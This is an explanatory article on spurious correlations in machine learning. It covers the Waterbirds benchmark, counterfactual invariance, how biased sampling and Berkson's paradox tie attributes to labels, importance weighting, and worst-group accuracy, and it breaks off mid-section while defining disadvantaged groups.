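# Spurious correlations from biased sampling, and the groups defined by label and attribute

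## What makes a correlation spurious

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is an association in the training data between the answer a model should give and some other property of the examples, where neither causes the other. A model that relies on this association can do well on data that resemble its training data but badly on other data. The problem occurs in medical imaging, face recognition and text classification. The usual introductory example is a classifier for photographs of birds.

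A classifier has to sort photographs of birds into waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, and landbirds. Waterbirds mostly appear in front of water and landbirds in front of trees, so a program could classify most photographs correctly from the scenery alone. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds to study this failure. They cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a water background (ocean or lake) or a land background (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training images, they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, and gave the remaining 5% of each the opposite background.

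The model has to predict the *label* y, which is either waterbird or landbird. The background is an *attribute* a, another property of the example that the model isn't asked to predict. The bird's body is a *core feature*, a part of the input that is relevant to the label itself. Predicting waterbird when the background is water, and landbird otherwise, is a *shortcut*, a prediction rule that relies on a spurious correlation. This shortcut is right on 95% of the training images, regardless of the proportion of waterbirds to landbirds.

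Nothing in standard training steers a model away from it. That training, *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), looks for the model settings θ that give the lowest average loss over the n training examples:

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; (xᵢ, yᵢ))

Here xᵢ is a photograph, yᵢ is its label, and ℓ is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The attribute a does not appear in the formula, so a correct answer counts the same whether it comes from the waves or the beak.

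*Average accuracy*, the share of all examples that a model classifies correctly, also hides the difference. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network by ERM until it fitted the training set perfectly. It classified 97.3% of new images correctly on average, but only 60.0% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The test set had balanced backgrounds, but they weighted each combination by its share of the training data when computing the average. The 97.3% is therefore the accuracy to expect if 95% of birds still appear in front of matching backgrounds.

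### Association without causation

In statistics, two variables correlate when changes in one tend to go with changes in the other. The correlation is causal if changing one variable would change the other, and spurious if it arose by chance or because a third variable affects both. For example, ice-cream sales and drownings rise together because hot weather increases both, so closing ice-cream kiosks would not prevent drownings.

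By that test, the background does not cause the label. When Sagawa and colleagues placed gulls against bamboo forests, the correct label stayed the same. Few datasets allow this check. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, point out that training data are usually a static snapshot of the world, in which nobody can intervene. Inferring causes from such a snapshot is very hard, and the leading models rarely use the methods that attempt it.

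The statistical definition also describes variables rather than classifiers, so a dataset can contain a spurious correlation that a given classifier ignores. To say what is wrong with a classifier that does use the background, we need a condition on the classifier's outputs.

### Counterfactual invariance

Developers often test a model by changing some detail that should not matter. Replace "tasty Mexican food" with "tasty Indian food" in a review, and a program that scores sentiment should return the same score. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turned this kind of stress test into a definition. Let X be the input, Y the label, and Z a further variable that may affect the input but that, in the analyst's view, should not affect the prediction. Write X(z) for the input as it would have been had Z taken the value z, with all else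 the same. Veitch and colleagues call a predictor f *counterfactually invariant* to Z when any two values z and z' lead to the same prediction:

f(X(z)) = f(X(z')),

leaving aside cases of probability zero. For the birds, Z is the background, and X(water) and X(land) are two pictures of the same gull in the same pose over different scenery. An invariant classifier gives both the same answer. The shortcut gives them opposite answers every time.

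This condition is about the model's prediction, but intuitions about what should matter come from how the true label behaves. Connecting the two requires an assumption about what causes what, and Veitch and colleagues consider two causal structures.

In the causal direction, the input causes the label. Readers of a product review decide whether to vote it helpful, so the text (X) causes the number of votes (Y). If changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" changes the predicted votes, the model depends on sentiment (Z). In the anti-causal direction, the label causes the input. A reviewer who thinks a film deserves four stars (Y) writes a text (X) to match. Here the concern is that a model's predicted rating might change with the film's genre (Z), for instance when "Hugh Grant" replaces "Adam Sandler".

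Whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label can depend on how one views the label. A bird's species affects the pixels in its photograph, so the bird classifier is anti-causal. But if the label records what an annotator decided after looking at the photograph, the photograph caused the label. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, calls the distinction "vexed" in language data for much the same reason, since the writer may have had the label in mind, or the annotator may have chosen it after reading the text.

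Whether the label Y and the attribute Z are correlated through a common cause or through how examples were selected, the input can be divided by its causal links to them. X* is the part that Z does not affect, which in a photograph is roughly the bird. Z determines the waves or trees, which have no causal link with Y. Other parts of the picture may be linked to both, such as a duck's feet, which the water can hide. A model trained by ERM will tend to use the waves because they reveal Z, which is correlated with Y in the sample.

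Veitch and colleagues call the association between Y and Z *purely spurious* when Y is independent of X given X* and Z:

Y ⊥ X | X*, Z

Anyone who knew the bird and the type of background would then learn nothing more about the label from the rest of the picture. Without the non-causal association between the background and the label, the bird alone would provide all the picture's information about the label.

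Many associations fail this condition. An enthusiastic customer may write a longer, more detailed review, and readers may find the detail helpful. Sentiment then affects the votes causally, through the writing, in addition to any non-causal association between the two. A predictor that is invariant to sentiment has to discard that detail, even if it would improve predictions in every new setting. Veitch and colleagues consider new data in which only the non-causal association has changed. They prove that if the association is purely spurious, and some technical conditions hold, the best invariant predictor also has the lowest worst-case loss. If the association is not purely spurious, this does not hold in general. Whether the lost accuracy is acceptable depends on the reason for excluding sentiment from the prediction.

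Invariance is hard to check directly because nobody observes the same real review written in two moods. However, it implies an independence condition that can be tested on data, and the condition differs between the two causal structures. If the label causes the input, an invariant model's predictions must be independent of Z among examples that share a label. For waterbirds, for example, the outputs should have the same distribution on water and on land. If the input causes the label and selection plays no part, the predictions must be independent of Z without conditioning on the label.

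Imposing the wrong condition can make a model worse. Waterbirds appear more often on water in the training images, so even a perfect classifier's outputs correlate with the background, and a penalty on all such correlation penalises correct answers. Veitch and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a language model on Amazon reviews to predict whether a product was tagged "Clothing", an anti-causal task, with sentiment as Z. Penalising unconditional dependence on sentiment made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives.

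Passing the right independence test still proves little about counterfactual invariance, which means that changing a variable Z would leave an outcome Y unchanged. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) gives an example in which Z and Y are both binary and Y = 1 half the time, whatever Z is. Two very different populations could produce this same data. In one, Y is always 0 for half the individuals and always 1 for the rest, so changing Z would change nothing. In the other, Y equals Z for half the individuals and is the opposite of Z for the rest, so changing Z would change every outcome. The paper proves that no set of independence conditions puts any bound on how often the outcome would change. It also shows that, for almost all causal models with discrete variables, a predictor is invariant only if it uses nothing that Z affects. If Z affects every input in such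 a model, only a constant predictor is invariant.

### How researchers use the word

Because this definition is so hard to apply, most machine-learning papers use something else. To measure how many do, Bell and Wang searched Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", and found 713 papers with at least one citation and a free PDF. They drew 200 of these at random and kept 49 after removing low-quality preprints and irrelevant papers, such as those about "shortcut connections", a component of network architecture. They added 16 frequently cited works from the bibliographies, coded all 65 independently and agreed on a shared codebook. Then, with a research assistant, they reviewed the other 513 papers and kept 222, for a total of 287.

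Twelve of the 287 used a causal definition. Far more common were four working criteria, and one paper could count under several.

| Criterion | A model should use correlations that | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisability | hold on unseen data | 126 | 44% |
| Relevance | bear on the task | 104 | 36% |
| Harmfulness | do no social or ethical harm | 80 | 28% |
| Human-likeness | a person would use for the same task | 53 | 18% |
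| Causal definition | reflect causation | 12 | 4% |

These counts show how researchers justify their work in print. A researcher may assume the causal definition without stating it.

Bell and Wang find a gap in each criterion. Relevance depends on the task, and the task may depend on which labels happen to be available. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has a class for the tench, a freshwater fish, and one picture in that class shows an angler posing with the catch. Only the fish counts as relevant, because the list of classes includes "tench" and "scuba diver" but not "angler" or "person". The generalisability criterion doesn't specify which new data a correlation must hold in. No correlation holds under every possible change, so all correlations would be spurious if they had to generalise everywhere.

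The human-likeness criterion depends on people seeing alike, but psychologists have found substantial differences in visual perception between societies. It is also an odd standard for medical software that developers hope will outperform doctors. A stable correlation may still be harmful. For example, most of the world's nurses are women, but an image generator that reproduces this fact may reinforce a stereotype.

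Definitions can shift within a single work. The survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes correlations as spurious because they tend to change when the data shift, then gives the statistical definition, and then formally requires that the attribute be "non-predictive" of the label. The attribute does predict the label in the training data, so "non-predictive" must refer to other data, which the definition doesn't specify.

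Newer papers also disagree on the definition. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026), on the memory of AI agents, uses the causal definition, under which an association is spurious if no arrow in the causal graph corresponds to it. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) bases its definition on surprise. Two traits that occur together in the fine-tuning data are spuriously correlated if they were independent in the much broader data the model saw earlier. For example, the data a model saw before being fine-tuned on insecure code gave it no reason to expect the code's author to have malicious intent.

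### Hard cases

The bird shortcut comes out as spurious on nearly any of these definitions. Other cases divide them.

Bell and Wang give the example of tidal range and the peak brightness of the night, which correlate because the phase of the moon drives both. Changing the tide would not change the brightness, so the correlation is spurious in the statistical sense. But it is also stable, so a model that predicted tides from night-time light might do fairly well, and the correlation meets the criterion of generalisability. Even a less stable correlation can be useful while conditions stay the same. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that relying on a spurious feature can improve performance on data drawn from the same source as the training data.

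Many researchers treat "non-causal" and "unreliable" as the same thing, and Eisenstein gives the argument that links them. A complex causal system consists of many fairly independent parts, and a move to a new setting usually changes only a few. In language, frequencies are the parts most likely to change, while the meanings of words mostly stay the same. Eisenstein's toy example is a grammar that produces opinions about pizza and sushi, with a number α between −1 and 1 that sets how strongly pizza goes with praise. The share of positive opinions among those about pizza is (1 + α)/2. With α = 0.8, 90% of opinions about pizza are positive. Among people who prefer sushi, α might be −0.8, and 10% would be positive. Reviewers who dislike pizza are much easier to imagine than reviewers who use "amazing" as a complaint.

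The argument establishes a tendency, and the moon is an exception. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, found that exceptions are common. For each prediction task, they identified the features that causally influence the target, trained models on those features alone, and compared them with models trained on all the features. The models with all the features were more accurate every time, in both the original domain and new ones. The causal models also lost at least as much accuracy when moved to a new domain.

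A reply, *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025), attributes the result to the data. Several causal features changed their relation to the target between domains, while non-causal ones stayed stable, so the tasks violated the assumptions under which causal features should generalize better. The result therefore does not refute the theory, but a practitioner still cannot assume that a causal feature will predict reliably in new data.

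The best-known medical case is a metal marker on chest X-rays. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and tested them on new images from both and on images from Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients purely by hospital therefore reached an AUC of 0.861 on the two sets combined. (AUC is the chance that a method ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it; guessing gives 0.5.)

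Technicians put a metal token in the corner of the X-ray to mark left and right, and its appearance differs between hospitals. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital, and its heatmap highlighted this token. Retellings, including those by Bell and Wang and by Ye and colleagues, usually say mistakenly that the pneumonia network detected it. The hospital network was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images, and it did not need the token, since most regions of an image were enough to identify the hospital.

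Another experiment provides the evidence that the pneumonia networks used the hospital as a cue. Zech and colleagues assembled sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital and 5% with pneumonia overall, and varied how many of the cases came from each hospital. When 5% of the patients from each hospital had pneumonia, the network's AUC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on the Indiana images. When the rates were 9.9% for Mount Sinai and 0.1% for NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on images from the same two hospitals but was only 0.641 on the Indiana images. The Indiana figures are rough because only 39 of its images showed pneumonia, but the gap of more than 0.25 is far too large to be due to chance.

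This association is non-causal, since moving a token does not affect a patient's lungs, and it fails in Indiana. It also helps less at the original hospitals than the combined score suggests. A network trained on the full data from both hospitals scored 0.931 on the combined test images, but 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. Much of the advantage came from ranking one hospital's patients against the other's, which doctors on a ward don't have to do.

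Later medical work has found the same problem. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, the networks for detecting COVID-19 lost half their predictive performance on images from other hospitals. Jarvis (2026), in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, reports MIT research in which the model with the best average performance could be the worst for 6 to 75% of the data in a new setting.

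Zech and colleagues also raise the opposite case. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, and in the NIH data the tube is often visible on the X-rays that count as positive, so a network might learn to detect the tube. This association is causal, because the condition led to the treatment, and it may well hold at other hospitals, because the treatment is common practice. But in an emergency department, where patients arrive without tubes, the network could miss the patients it is supposed to find. Considering what the diagnosis is for would expose this fault, while applying the causal definition or testing the network at other hospitals might not.

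The correlation between gender and hair colour is even harder to classify. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, 95% of the pictures of blond people show women. Networks trained to recognise blond hair tend to use gender as well, and the ERM network of Sagawa and colleagues was 94.8% accurate on average but only 41.1% accurate on its worst combination of hair colour and gender. The correlation may be partly causal, since gender plausibly influences who dyes their hair, and it may be reliable, at least among celebrities. Bell and Wang observe that researchers deem it spurious because gender is a sensitive attribute, although this correlation is unlikely to do much representational harm. The simplest objection to using gender is that it is irrelevant, since the hair itself is visible in the picture.

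Veitch and colleagues leave the analyst to decide, for each application, whether such dependencies are spurious, and Eisenstein argues that spuriousness can't be meaningfully defined without domain knowledge. Someone has to choose which variable should not matter, which new settings count, and whether causal routes like the detailed review or the chest tube are spurious. Sagawa and colleagues treated the background as irrelevant in their bird images. That choice suits a test of whether a network can recognise a bird, but a birdwatcher looking at a distant silhouette over open sea would sensibly count the sea as evidence.

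## How biased sampling ties an attribute to a label

The sea is evidence for the birdwatcher because waterbirds spend more time over it than landbirds do. Birds and backgrounds can be unrelated in a population but associated in a training set drawn from it, if whoever assembled the set was more likely to pick some pairings than others. This is *sampling bias*, which *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes as some members of a population being systematically more likely to enter the sample than others.

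### Inclusion rates and the odds ratio

Let S equal 1 if an example enters the training data and 0 if it does not. In the population, each combination of label y and attribute a has probability P(y, a). Write r(y, a) for the inclusion rate P(S = 1 | y, a), the chance that an example with that label and attribute gets in. By Bayes' rule, the training data follow

P(y, a | S = 1) = r(y, a) P(y, a) / P(S = 1).

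The denominator is the share of the whole population that gets in, so it is the same for every combination.

The *odds ratio* measures how strongly a two-valued label and a two-valued attribute go together. To compute it for the birds, divide the number of waterbirds per landbird among pictures with water by the same number among pictures with land. With y₁ for waterbird, y₀ for landbird, a₁ for water and a₀ for land, that is

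OR = P(y₁, a₁) P(y₀, a₀) / [P(y₁, a₀) P(y₀, a₁)].

An odds ratio of 1 means that label and attribute are independent. To get the odds ratio in the training data, replace each probability by its sample version. P(S = 1) then appears twice above the line and twice below it, and cancels, which leaves

OR in the sample = OR in the population × r(y₁, a₁) r(y₀, a₀) / [r(y₁, a₀) r(y₀, a₁)].

The last factor is the *cross-ratio* of the four inclusion rates. Epidemiologists have long used this formula, with a disease as the label and an exposure as the attribute. *The Directions of Selection Bias* (Jiang and Ding, 2016) gives a short proof.

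A hypothetical population of 10,000 photographs has 2,500 for each combination of bird type and background, so the two are independent. The table shows the expected sample counts under two sets of inclusion rates, one that depends on whether bird and background match and one that depends only on the bird.

| Combination | Population | Rate depends on the match | Rate depends on the label |
|---|---|---|---|
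| Waterbird on water | 2,500 | 950 (rate 0.38) | 950 (rate 0.38) |
| Waterbird on land | 2,500 | 50 (rate 0.02) | 950 (rate 0.38) |
| Landbird on water | 2,500 | 50 (rate 0.02) | 50 (rate 0.02) |
| Landbird on land | 2,500 | 950 (rate 0.38) | 50 (rate 0.02) |
| Odds ratio | 1 | 361 | 1 |

When the sampling rate depends on whether the bird matches its background, 95% of each kind of bird appears on its usual background, and the odds ratio rises from 1 to 0.38² / 0.02² = 361. When the rate depends only on the label, waterbirds outnumber landbirds by 19 to 1 on both backgrounds, so knowing the background doesn't help predict the bird. Selecting on the background alone also leaves the odds ratio at 1.

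Selection can even depend on both the label and the attribute without creating a correlation, provided that the two effects multiply. Suppose waterbirds are four times as likely to be selected as landbirds, and pictures with water five times as likely as pictures with land. Selection rates of 0.40, 0.08, 0.10 and 0.02, in the order of the table, give 1,000, 200, 250 and 50 images. There are four waterbirds per landbird on either background, so the odds ratio is 1, even though the smallest combination has only 50 images, as few as in the biased sample.

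Medical researchers rely on this cancellation in case-control studies, which recruit most of the people with a disease and a small fraction of those without it. This imbalance does not distort the odds ratio as long as researchers choose the healthy participants independently of their exposure.

A single distorted inclusion rate is enough to create a correlation. Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, suggest that this happened in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax administration falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud. The data behind its risk model relied heavily on tips from citizens. If people were more likely to report a foreigner than a Dutch neighbour for the same offence, fraud by foreigners would have been over-represented in the data. Favier and colleagues present this reporting habit as plausible but not established. Tripling the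 inclusion rate of foreigners who committed fraud alone would triple the odds ratio between nationality and fraud.

### How selection shifts a model's predictions

A classifier sees whole pictures, so what matters for its predictions is the odds of each label given a picture x with attribute a. Favier and colleagues derive how selection changes them. They assume that, once the label and the attribute are fixed, nothing else about an example affects its chance of getting in. Applying Bayes' rule to each label and dividing gives

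P(y₁ | x, a, S = 1) / P(y₀ | x, a, S = 1) = [r(y₁, a) / r(y₀, a)] × P(y₁ | x, a) / P(y₀ | x, a).

In the sample with 95% matching pairs, the factor in square brackets is 0.38 / 0.02 = 19 for pictures with water and 1/19 for pictures with land, and the ratio of the two is the cross-ratio, 361. If a silhouette is equally likely to be either kind of bird, a model that fits the sample's probabilities will give it a 95% chance of being a waterbird over water and 5% over land. If the body makes a landbird four times as likely as a waterbird, the correct probability of a waterbird is 20%, but over water the model will put it at 83%. If the body makes a landbird a thousand times as likely, the model will still give a landbird a probability of 98% over water. So biased sampling alone would cause an ideal model to make mistakes only about birds that are hard to recognise.

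When inclusion depends only on the label, the factor is the same number, r, for every picture. *Logistic regression* is a simple model that adds up weighted features to get the logarithm of the odds. *A Framework for Understanding Selection Bias in Real-World Healthcare Data* (2023) shows that a constant factor puts this model's intercept off by log r but leaves the weights on the features correct. A developer who knows r can subtract log r from every score.

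Favier and colleagues point out that when inclusion depends on the pairing of label and attribute, the correction amounts to using a separate decision threshold for each value of the attribute. The bird model should predict "waterbird" over water only when its odds for waterbird exceed 19 to 1, and over land whenever they exceed 1 to 19. This requires knowing the inclusion rates and the background of each new picture. It also assumes that selection depends only on the type of bird and the background. If collectors kept landbirds on water only when the bird was large and sharp, the shift in odds would vary from picture to picture.

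### Selection on a common effect

Biased sampling often comes from a rule about a third property that depends on both the label and the attribute, since few collectors deliberately set inclusion rates by label and attribute. Veitch and colleagues describe a dataset restricted to films with at least 100 reviews. Most romantic comedies get that many, but only excellent horror films do, so the rule creates an association between genre and score.

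Suppose that half the films in each genre are excellent, and that 60% of excellent horror films reach 100 reviews but only 5% of other horror films do. Suppose also that 80% of romantic comedies reach 100 reviews, whether or not they are excellent. The cross-ratio is then (0.60 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80) = 12. In the dataset, 92% of the horror films are excellent, compared with 50% of the romantic comedies. A model trained on this dataset could learn to raise its predicted score at any mention of a haunted house.

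Statisticians call this *Berkson's paradox*, or collider bias. Two independent causes become dependent when we look only at cases that share a given effect of both. The name comes from Berkson (1946), *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data*. Jiang and Ding describe its numerical examples, in which two diseases are independent in the population but associated among hospital patients, because each disease affects the chance of admission.

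The association can be positive or negative. Suppose a hospital admits 10% of people with neither disease and 30% of people with just one. If the diseases' effects on the admission rate are additive, it admits 50% of people with both, and the cross-ratio is (0.50 × 0.10) / (0.30 × 0.30) = 0.56. Patients with one disease are then less likely to have the other. The association would be positive only if the hospital admitted more than 90% of people with both. Popular illustrations of the paradox mostly show negative correlations, but Jiang and Ding note that the associations in Berkson's own examples were positive.

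They also prove that if both variables raise the chance of inclusion, and their joint effect is no greater than the sum of their separate effects, the odds ratio in the sample cannot exceed the true one. This can be useful when the inclusion rates are unknown. For example, a case-control study found an odds ratio of 1.42 between sudden infant death and the mother's use of antibiotics in pregnancy. If the rule's conditions held there, the true odds ratio was at least 1.42.

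A similar process may affect the text that language models learn from. In *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks*, McMilin (2024) argues that gender used to have more effect than it does now on a person's access to the resources that get people written about, for instance on Wikipedia. Date and gender would then both affect who appears in the text, and text about earlier decades would include too few women. To test this, McMilin gave language models sentences such as "In 1953, [blank] was a teenager" and recorded the probability of each pronoun. The models, from BERT to GPT-4 Turbo, showed correlations of gender with both date and country, and model size made little difference.

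McMilin could not inspect the training data of most of these models, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. The case also shows that whether a sample is biased depends on the population it is compared with. A collection with few women from 1953 misrepresents the people alive that year, but it could be a fair sample of everything written about those people.

### Other sources of the same correlation

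An association between label and attribute can also come from *confounding*, where a common cause affects both. In another example from Veitch and colleagues, people who review books may be more positive than people who review clothing, and book buyers may also be more likely to vote a review helpful. Positive reviews then get more helpful votes in the population, and even a random sample will reproduce the association.

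Researchers have to adjust for a common cause to remove confounding, but they must avoid conditioning on a common effect, which creates selection bias. *Addressing Selection and Confounding Biases in Dental Claims Data* explains the difference with insurance records that cover both gum treatment and diabetes. In those records, one common effect is having both the dental and the medical insurance that puts a patient in the database. A developer can remove the confounding in the reviews by comparing books only with books. But anyone who trains on a finished dataset has already conditioned on inclusion, because the excluded examples are missing.

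When the input causes the label, the independence test that a counterfactually invariant model should pass also depends on whether the association between attribute and label comes from selection or confounding. Veitch and colleagues show that if the association is purely spurious and comes from selection alone, the test must compare examples with the same label, as it does when the label causes the input.

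Chance can produce a correlation even when the inclusion rates are unbiased. Ye and colleagues list such sampling noise among the sources of spurious correlations. If half of all waterbirds appear on water, a random sample of 20 waterbirds has about a 2% chance of including 15 or more on water. That is unlikely for any one attribute, but photographs differ in many ways. Among 1,000 independent yes-or-no attributes that each apply to half the population, about 20 would be present in at least 15 of the 20 pictures. More data fixes this problem. In a random sample of 1,000 waterbirds, the share on water would rarely be more than three percentage points from 50%. But a larger sample collected with the same biased inclusion rates would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong odds ratio.

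In some datasets, people wrote the examples specifically for the dataset, and the correlation comes from their writing habits. When asked for a sentence that contradicts another, many people use a negation word like "never". The writers therefore produced fewer contradictions without negation, even though no one excluded them.

Finally, the label and attribute may often occur together in the world. Cows often stand in grass, as McMilin notes, so an unbiased collection of cow photographs will contain a lot of grass. The odds ratio is high even though the inclusion rates are equal. A model that relies on the grass will do well on other typical photographs but may fail on a cow on a beach. The collection is biased only if it should have represented something other than the cows people normally see.

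### Where the correlations in the benchmarks come from

Researchers often test remedies for spurious correlations on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, whose correlations have quite different origins.

Sagawa and colleagues deliberately created the correlation in Waterbirds by pasting 95% of each kind of bird onto its usual background. They did not sample these pictures from a population of birds, but the result has the same structure as the sample with rates of 0.38 and 0.02. The odds ratio is about 361 regardless of how many waterbirds and landbirds there are. Because they controlled the pasting, they could also balance the backgrounds in the test set. They could not do this for the other two datasets, where they had no way to generate more examples of the rare combinations.

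Li and colleagues analyse a mathematical version of this design. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the attribute matches it with probability ρ. The odds ratio is (ρ / (1 − ρ))², which is 1 for fair sampling (ρ = 0.5) and 361 for Waterbirds (ρ = 0.95). The model assumes that the attribute is unrelated to the label in the true population, which fits pasted backgrounds better than most real data.

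The correlation between blond hair and gender in CelebA's celebrity photographs probably has several sources. Some of it may reflect a real difference in how often women and men dye their hair blond. Selection could add to it if, for example, blond hair helps women become famous more than it helps men. Fame would then be a common effect of hair colour and gender, of the kind Berkson described. The photographs alone cannot separate these sources. Separating them would require data on hair colour and gender among people who are not celebrities, and someone would have to decide whether the model is meant for those people.

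MultiNLI is a collection of sentence pairs for *natural language inference*, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Crowdworkers, people paid for small online tasks, received a sentence and wrote new ones to fit each label. The contradictions contain negation words unusually often, which Sagawa and colleagues, citing earlier work, attribute to the crowdsourcing. They count a pair as having the attribute if the written sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". So the correlation comes from the workers' writing habits, and there is no natural population of such pairs that would give a correct rate of negation.

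### Undoing the bias with weights

If the inclusion rates are known, a standard correction is to count each example in inverse proportion to its chance of getting in. Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008), in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, set out the theory of this *importance weighting*. An example z, meaning an input together with its label, gets the weight

w(z) = P(S = 1) / P(S = 1 | z).

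By Bayes' rule, P(z) = w(z) P(z | S = 1), so multiplying the sample's distribution by the weight gives the population's. The weighted average loss on the training data therefore equals, in expectation, the loss on the population.

In the bird example, the sample includes 2,000 of the 10,000 pictures, so P(S = 1) = 0.2. A matching picture gets the weight 0.2 / 0.38 ≈ 0.53 and a mismatched one gets 0.2 / 0.02 = 10. The 950 waterbirds on water then count as 500, and so do the 50 on land. The odds ratio is back to 1. This guarantee applies to the loss that training minimises, but it does not imply that the weights change what a large network learns.

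The inclusion rates are seldom known. When inclusion depends only on the input, Cortes and colleagues estimate them from a large unlabelled collection that represents the population. They count what share of the copies of each input also appear in the labelled sample, grouping similar inputs when exact copies are rare. If inclusion also depends on the label, the count gives only an average rate over the labels. For a family of methods that includes support vector machines, Cortes and colleagues prove that errors in the weights change the model's error by at most a proportional amount. The bound is tighter when training penalises complex models more heavily.

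Favier and colleagues show that the biased sample alone cannot determine the rates, because many sets of rates fit the same data. Even someone who knew that bird and background were independent in the population could infer only that the cross-ratio of the rates was 361. The 950, 50, 50 and 950 pictures might come from the balanced population described above, or equally from one with 95% landbirds and 95% land backgrounds, in which a waterbird on water was 361 times as likely to be sampled as any other picture. The correct weights would be very different in the two cases. *Bias due to differential participation in case-control studies* likewise concludes that estimating the effect of a risk factor that also affects participation requires reference data on the underlying population.

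Without complete reference data, researchers can try a range of assumptions. Bokern, Rentsch and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying selection bias due to unobserved patients in pharmacoepidemiologic studies*, did this for patients with chronic lung disease who were in hospital with COVID-19. Of the 107 who used inhalers containing a steroid, 42 died, as did 50 of the 133 who used other inhalers, an odds ratio of 1.07. But some severely ill people never reached hospital. Death records showed how many of them had died, but the number who had recovered was unknown, so Bokern and colleagues assumed various death rates for this group and divided the observed odds ratio by the resulting cross-ratio. If the odds of death were the same outside hospital as inside, the corrected odds ratio stayed at 1.07. Doubling the odds outside hospital for steroid users alone raised it to 1.28, and halving them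 lowered it to 0.81. The direction of the association depended on the assumption, although all the confidence intervals included 1.

Assumptions about sampling rates don't help if one of the rates is zero. Cortes and colleagues have to assume that every example in the population has some chance of entering the sample. If an example had no chance, calculating its weight would require dividing by zero, and the sample would not contain it anyway. If no mediocre horror film ever reached 100 reviews, no weighting of the remaining films could show how to recognise one.

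Suppose the training set has no landbirds on water and no waterbirds on land. A model that uses only the bird and a model that uses only the background then give the same answer on every training picture, so they have the same loss under any weights, even though they give different answers on every picture of the missing kinds. A combination can also be missing by chance. If landbirds on water had an inclusion rate of 1 in 2,500, the sample would contain one such picture on average, but about 37% of the time it would contain none. The correct weights would be right on average over many such samples, but a sample without the picture would have no such picture to weight. The developer would have to collect pictures of landbirds on water or bring in outside knowledge that the background should not matter.

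## Dividing the data by label and attribute

Knowing that a training set has 4,795 photographs does not tell a developer how many of them show landbirds on water. Researchers therefore divide the data into groups, one for each combination of label and attribute, and then count and score each group separately. If Y is the set of labels and A the set of attribute values, the set of groups is

G = Y × A,

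which contains every pair g = (y, a). Two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. MultiNLI has three labels, and a sentence either contains a negation word or does not, so it has six. The groups form a *partition*, meaning that every example belongs to exactly one of them. Sorting examples this way requires a *group annotation*, a record of each example's attribute value. The model does not get this record when it makes predictions.

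### Worst-group accuracy

A model f has an accuracy on each group, Acc(g) = P(f(x) = y | g), and its *worst-group accuracy* is the lowest of these:

worst-group accuracy = min over g in G of Acc(g).

A classifier that predicts the bird type from the background alone is right on 95% of the Waterbirds training images, but its worst-group accuracy is 0% because it misclassifies every bird on the opposite background.

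Worst-group accuracy takes the minimum because developers often don't know how common each group will be where people use the model. If the proportions change to q(g) but the pictures within each group stay of the same kind, the new average accuracy is Σ q(g) Acc(g). A weighted average can't be lower than the smallest value being averaged, so average accuracy is at least the worst-group accuracy for every possible mixture of the groups, as Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*. The two are equal if all the new examples come from the model's worst group. The guarantee no longer holds if the pictures within the groups change, for example if the new landbirds stand in a desert.

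A change in group proportions is called *subpopulation shift*. It differs from the two kinds of shift that statisticians most often assume, covariate shift and label shift. In *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the probability of each label given an input stays the same. In *label shift*, the labels become more or less common but the mix of inputs within each label stays the same. If more waterbirds appear on land, pictures of waterbirds look different, which rules out label shift. An unclear silhouette over land is now more likely to be a waterbird, which rules out covariate shift. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) makes this argument and notes that subpopulation shift has received less attention than the other two.

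A low worst-group accuracy does not prove that a model uses a shortcut. A program that answers "not blond" to every CelebA photograph ignores gender and is right about 85% of the training images, but its worst-group accuracy is 0%. Worst-group accuracy also leaves out precision. It measures the share of blond men the model recognises as blond, but not the share of its "blond" answers that are correct. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, trained over 10,000 models on 12 datasets and found that higher worst-group accuracy tended to go with lower worst-case precision. They warn that this matters in medical diagnosis, where a false alarm can do harm.

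### Three definitions of a disadvantaged group

There are at least three ways to identify "the minority groups" from the training counts, though papers often use the term as if there were only one.

The simplest is to take the groups with the fewest examples.

Another is to ask whether a pairing is rarer than it would be if label and attribute were independent. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, use the ratio

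B(y, a) = P(a | y) / P(a).

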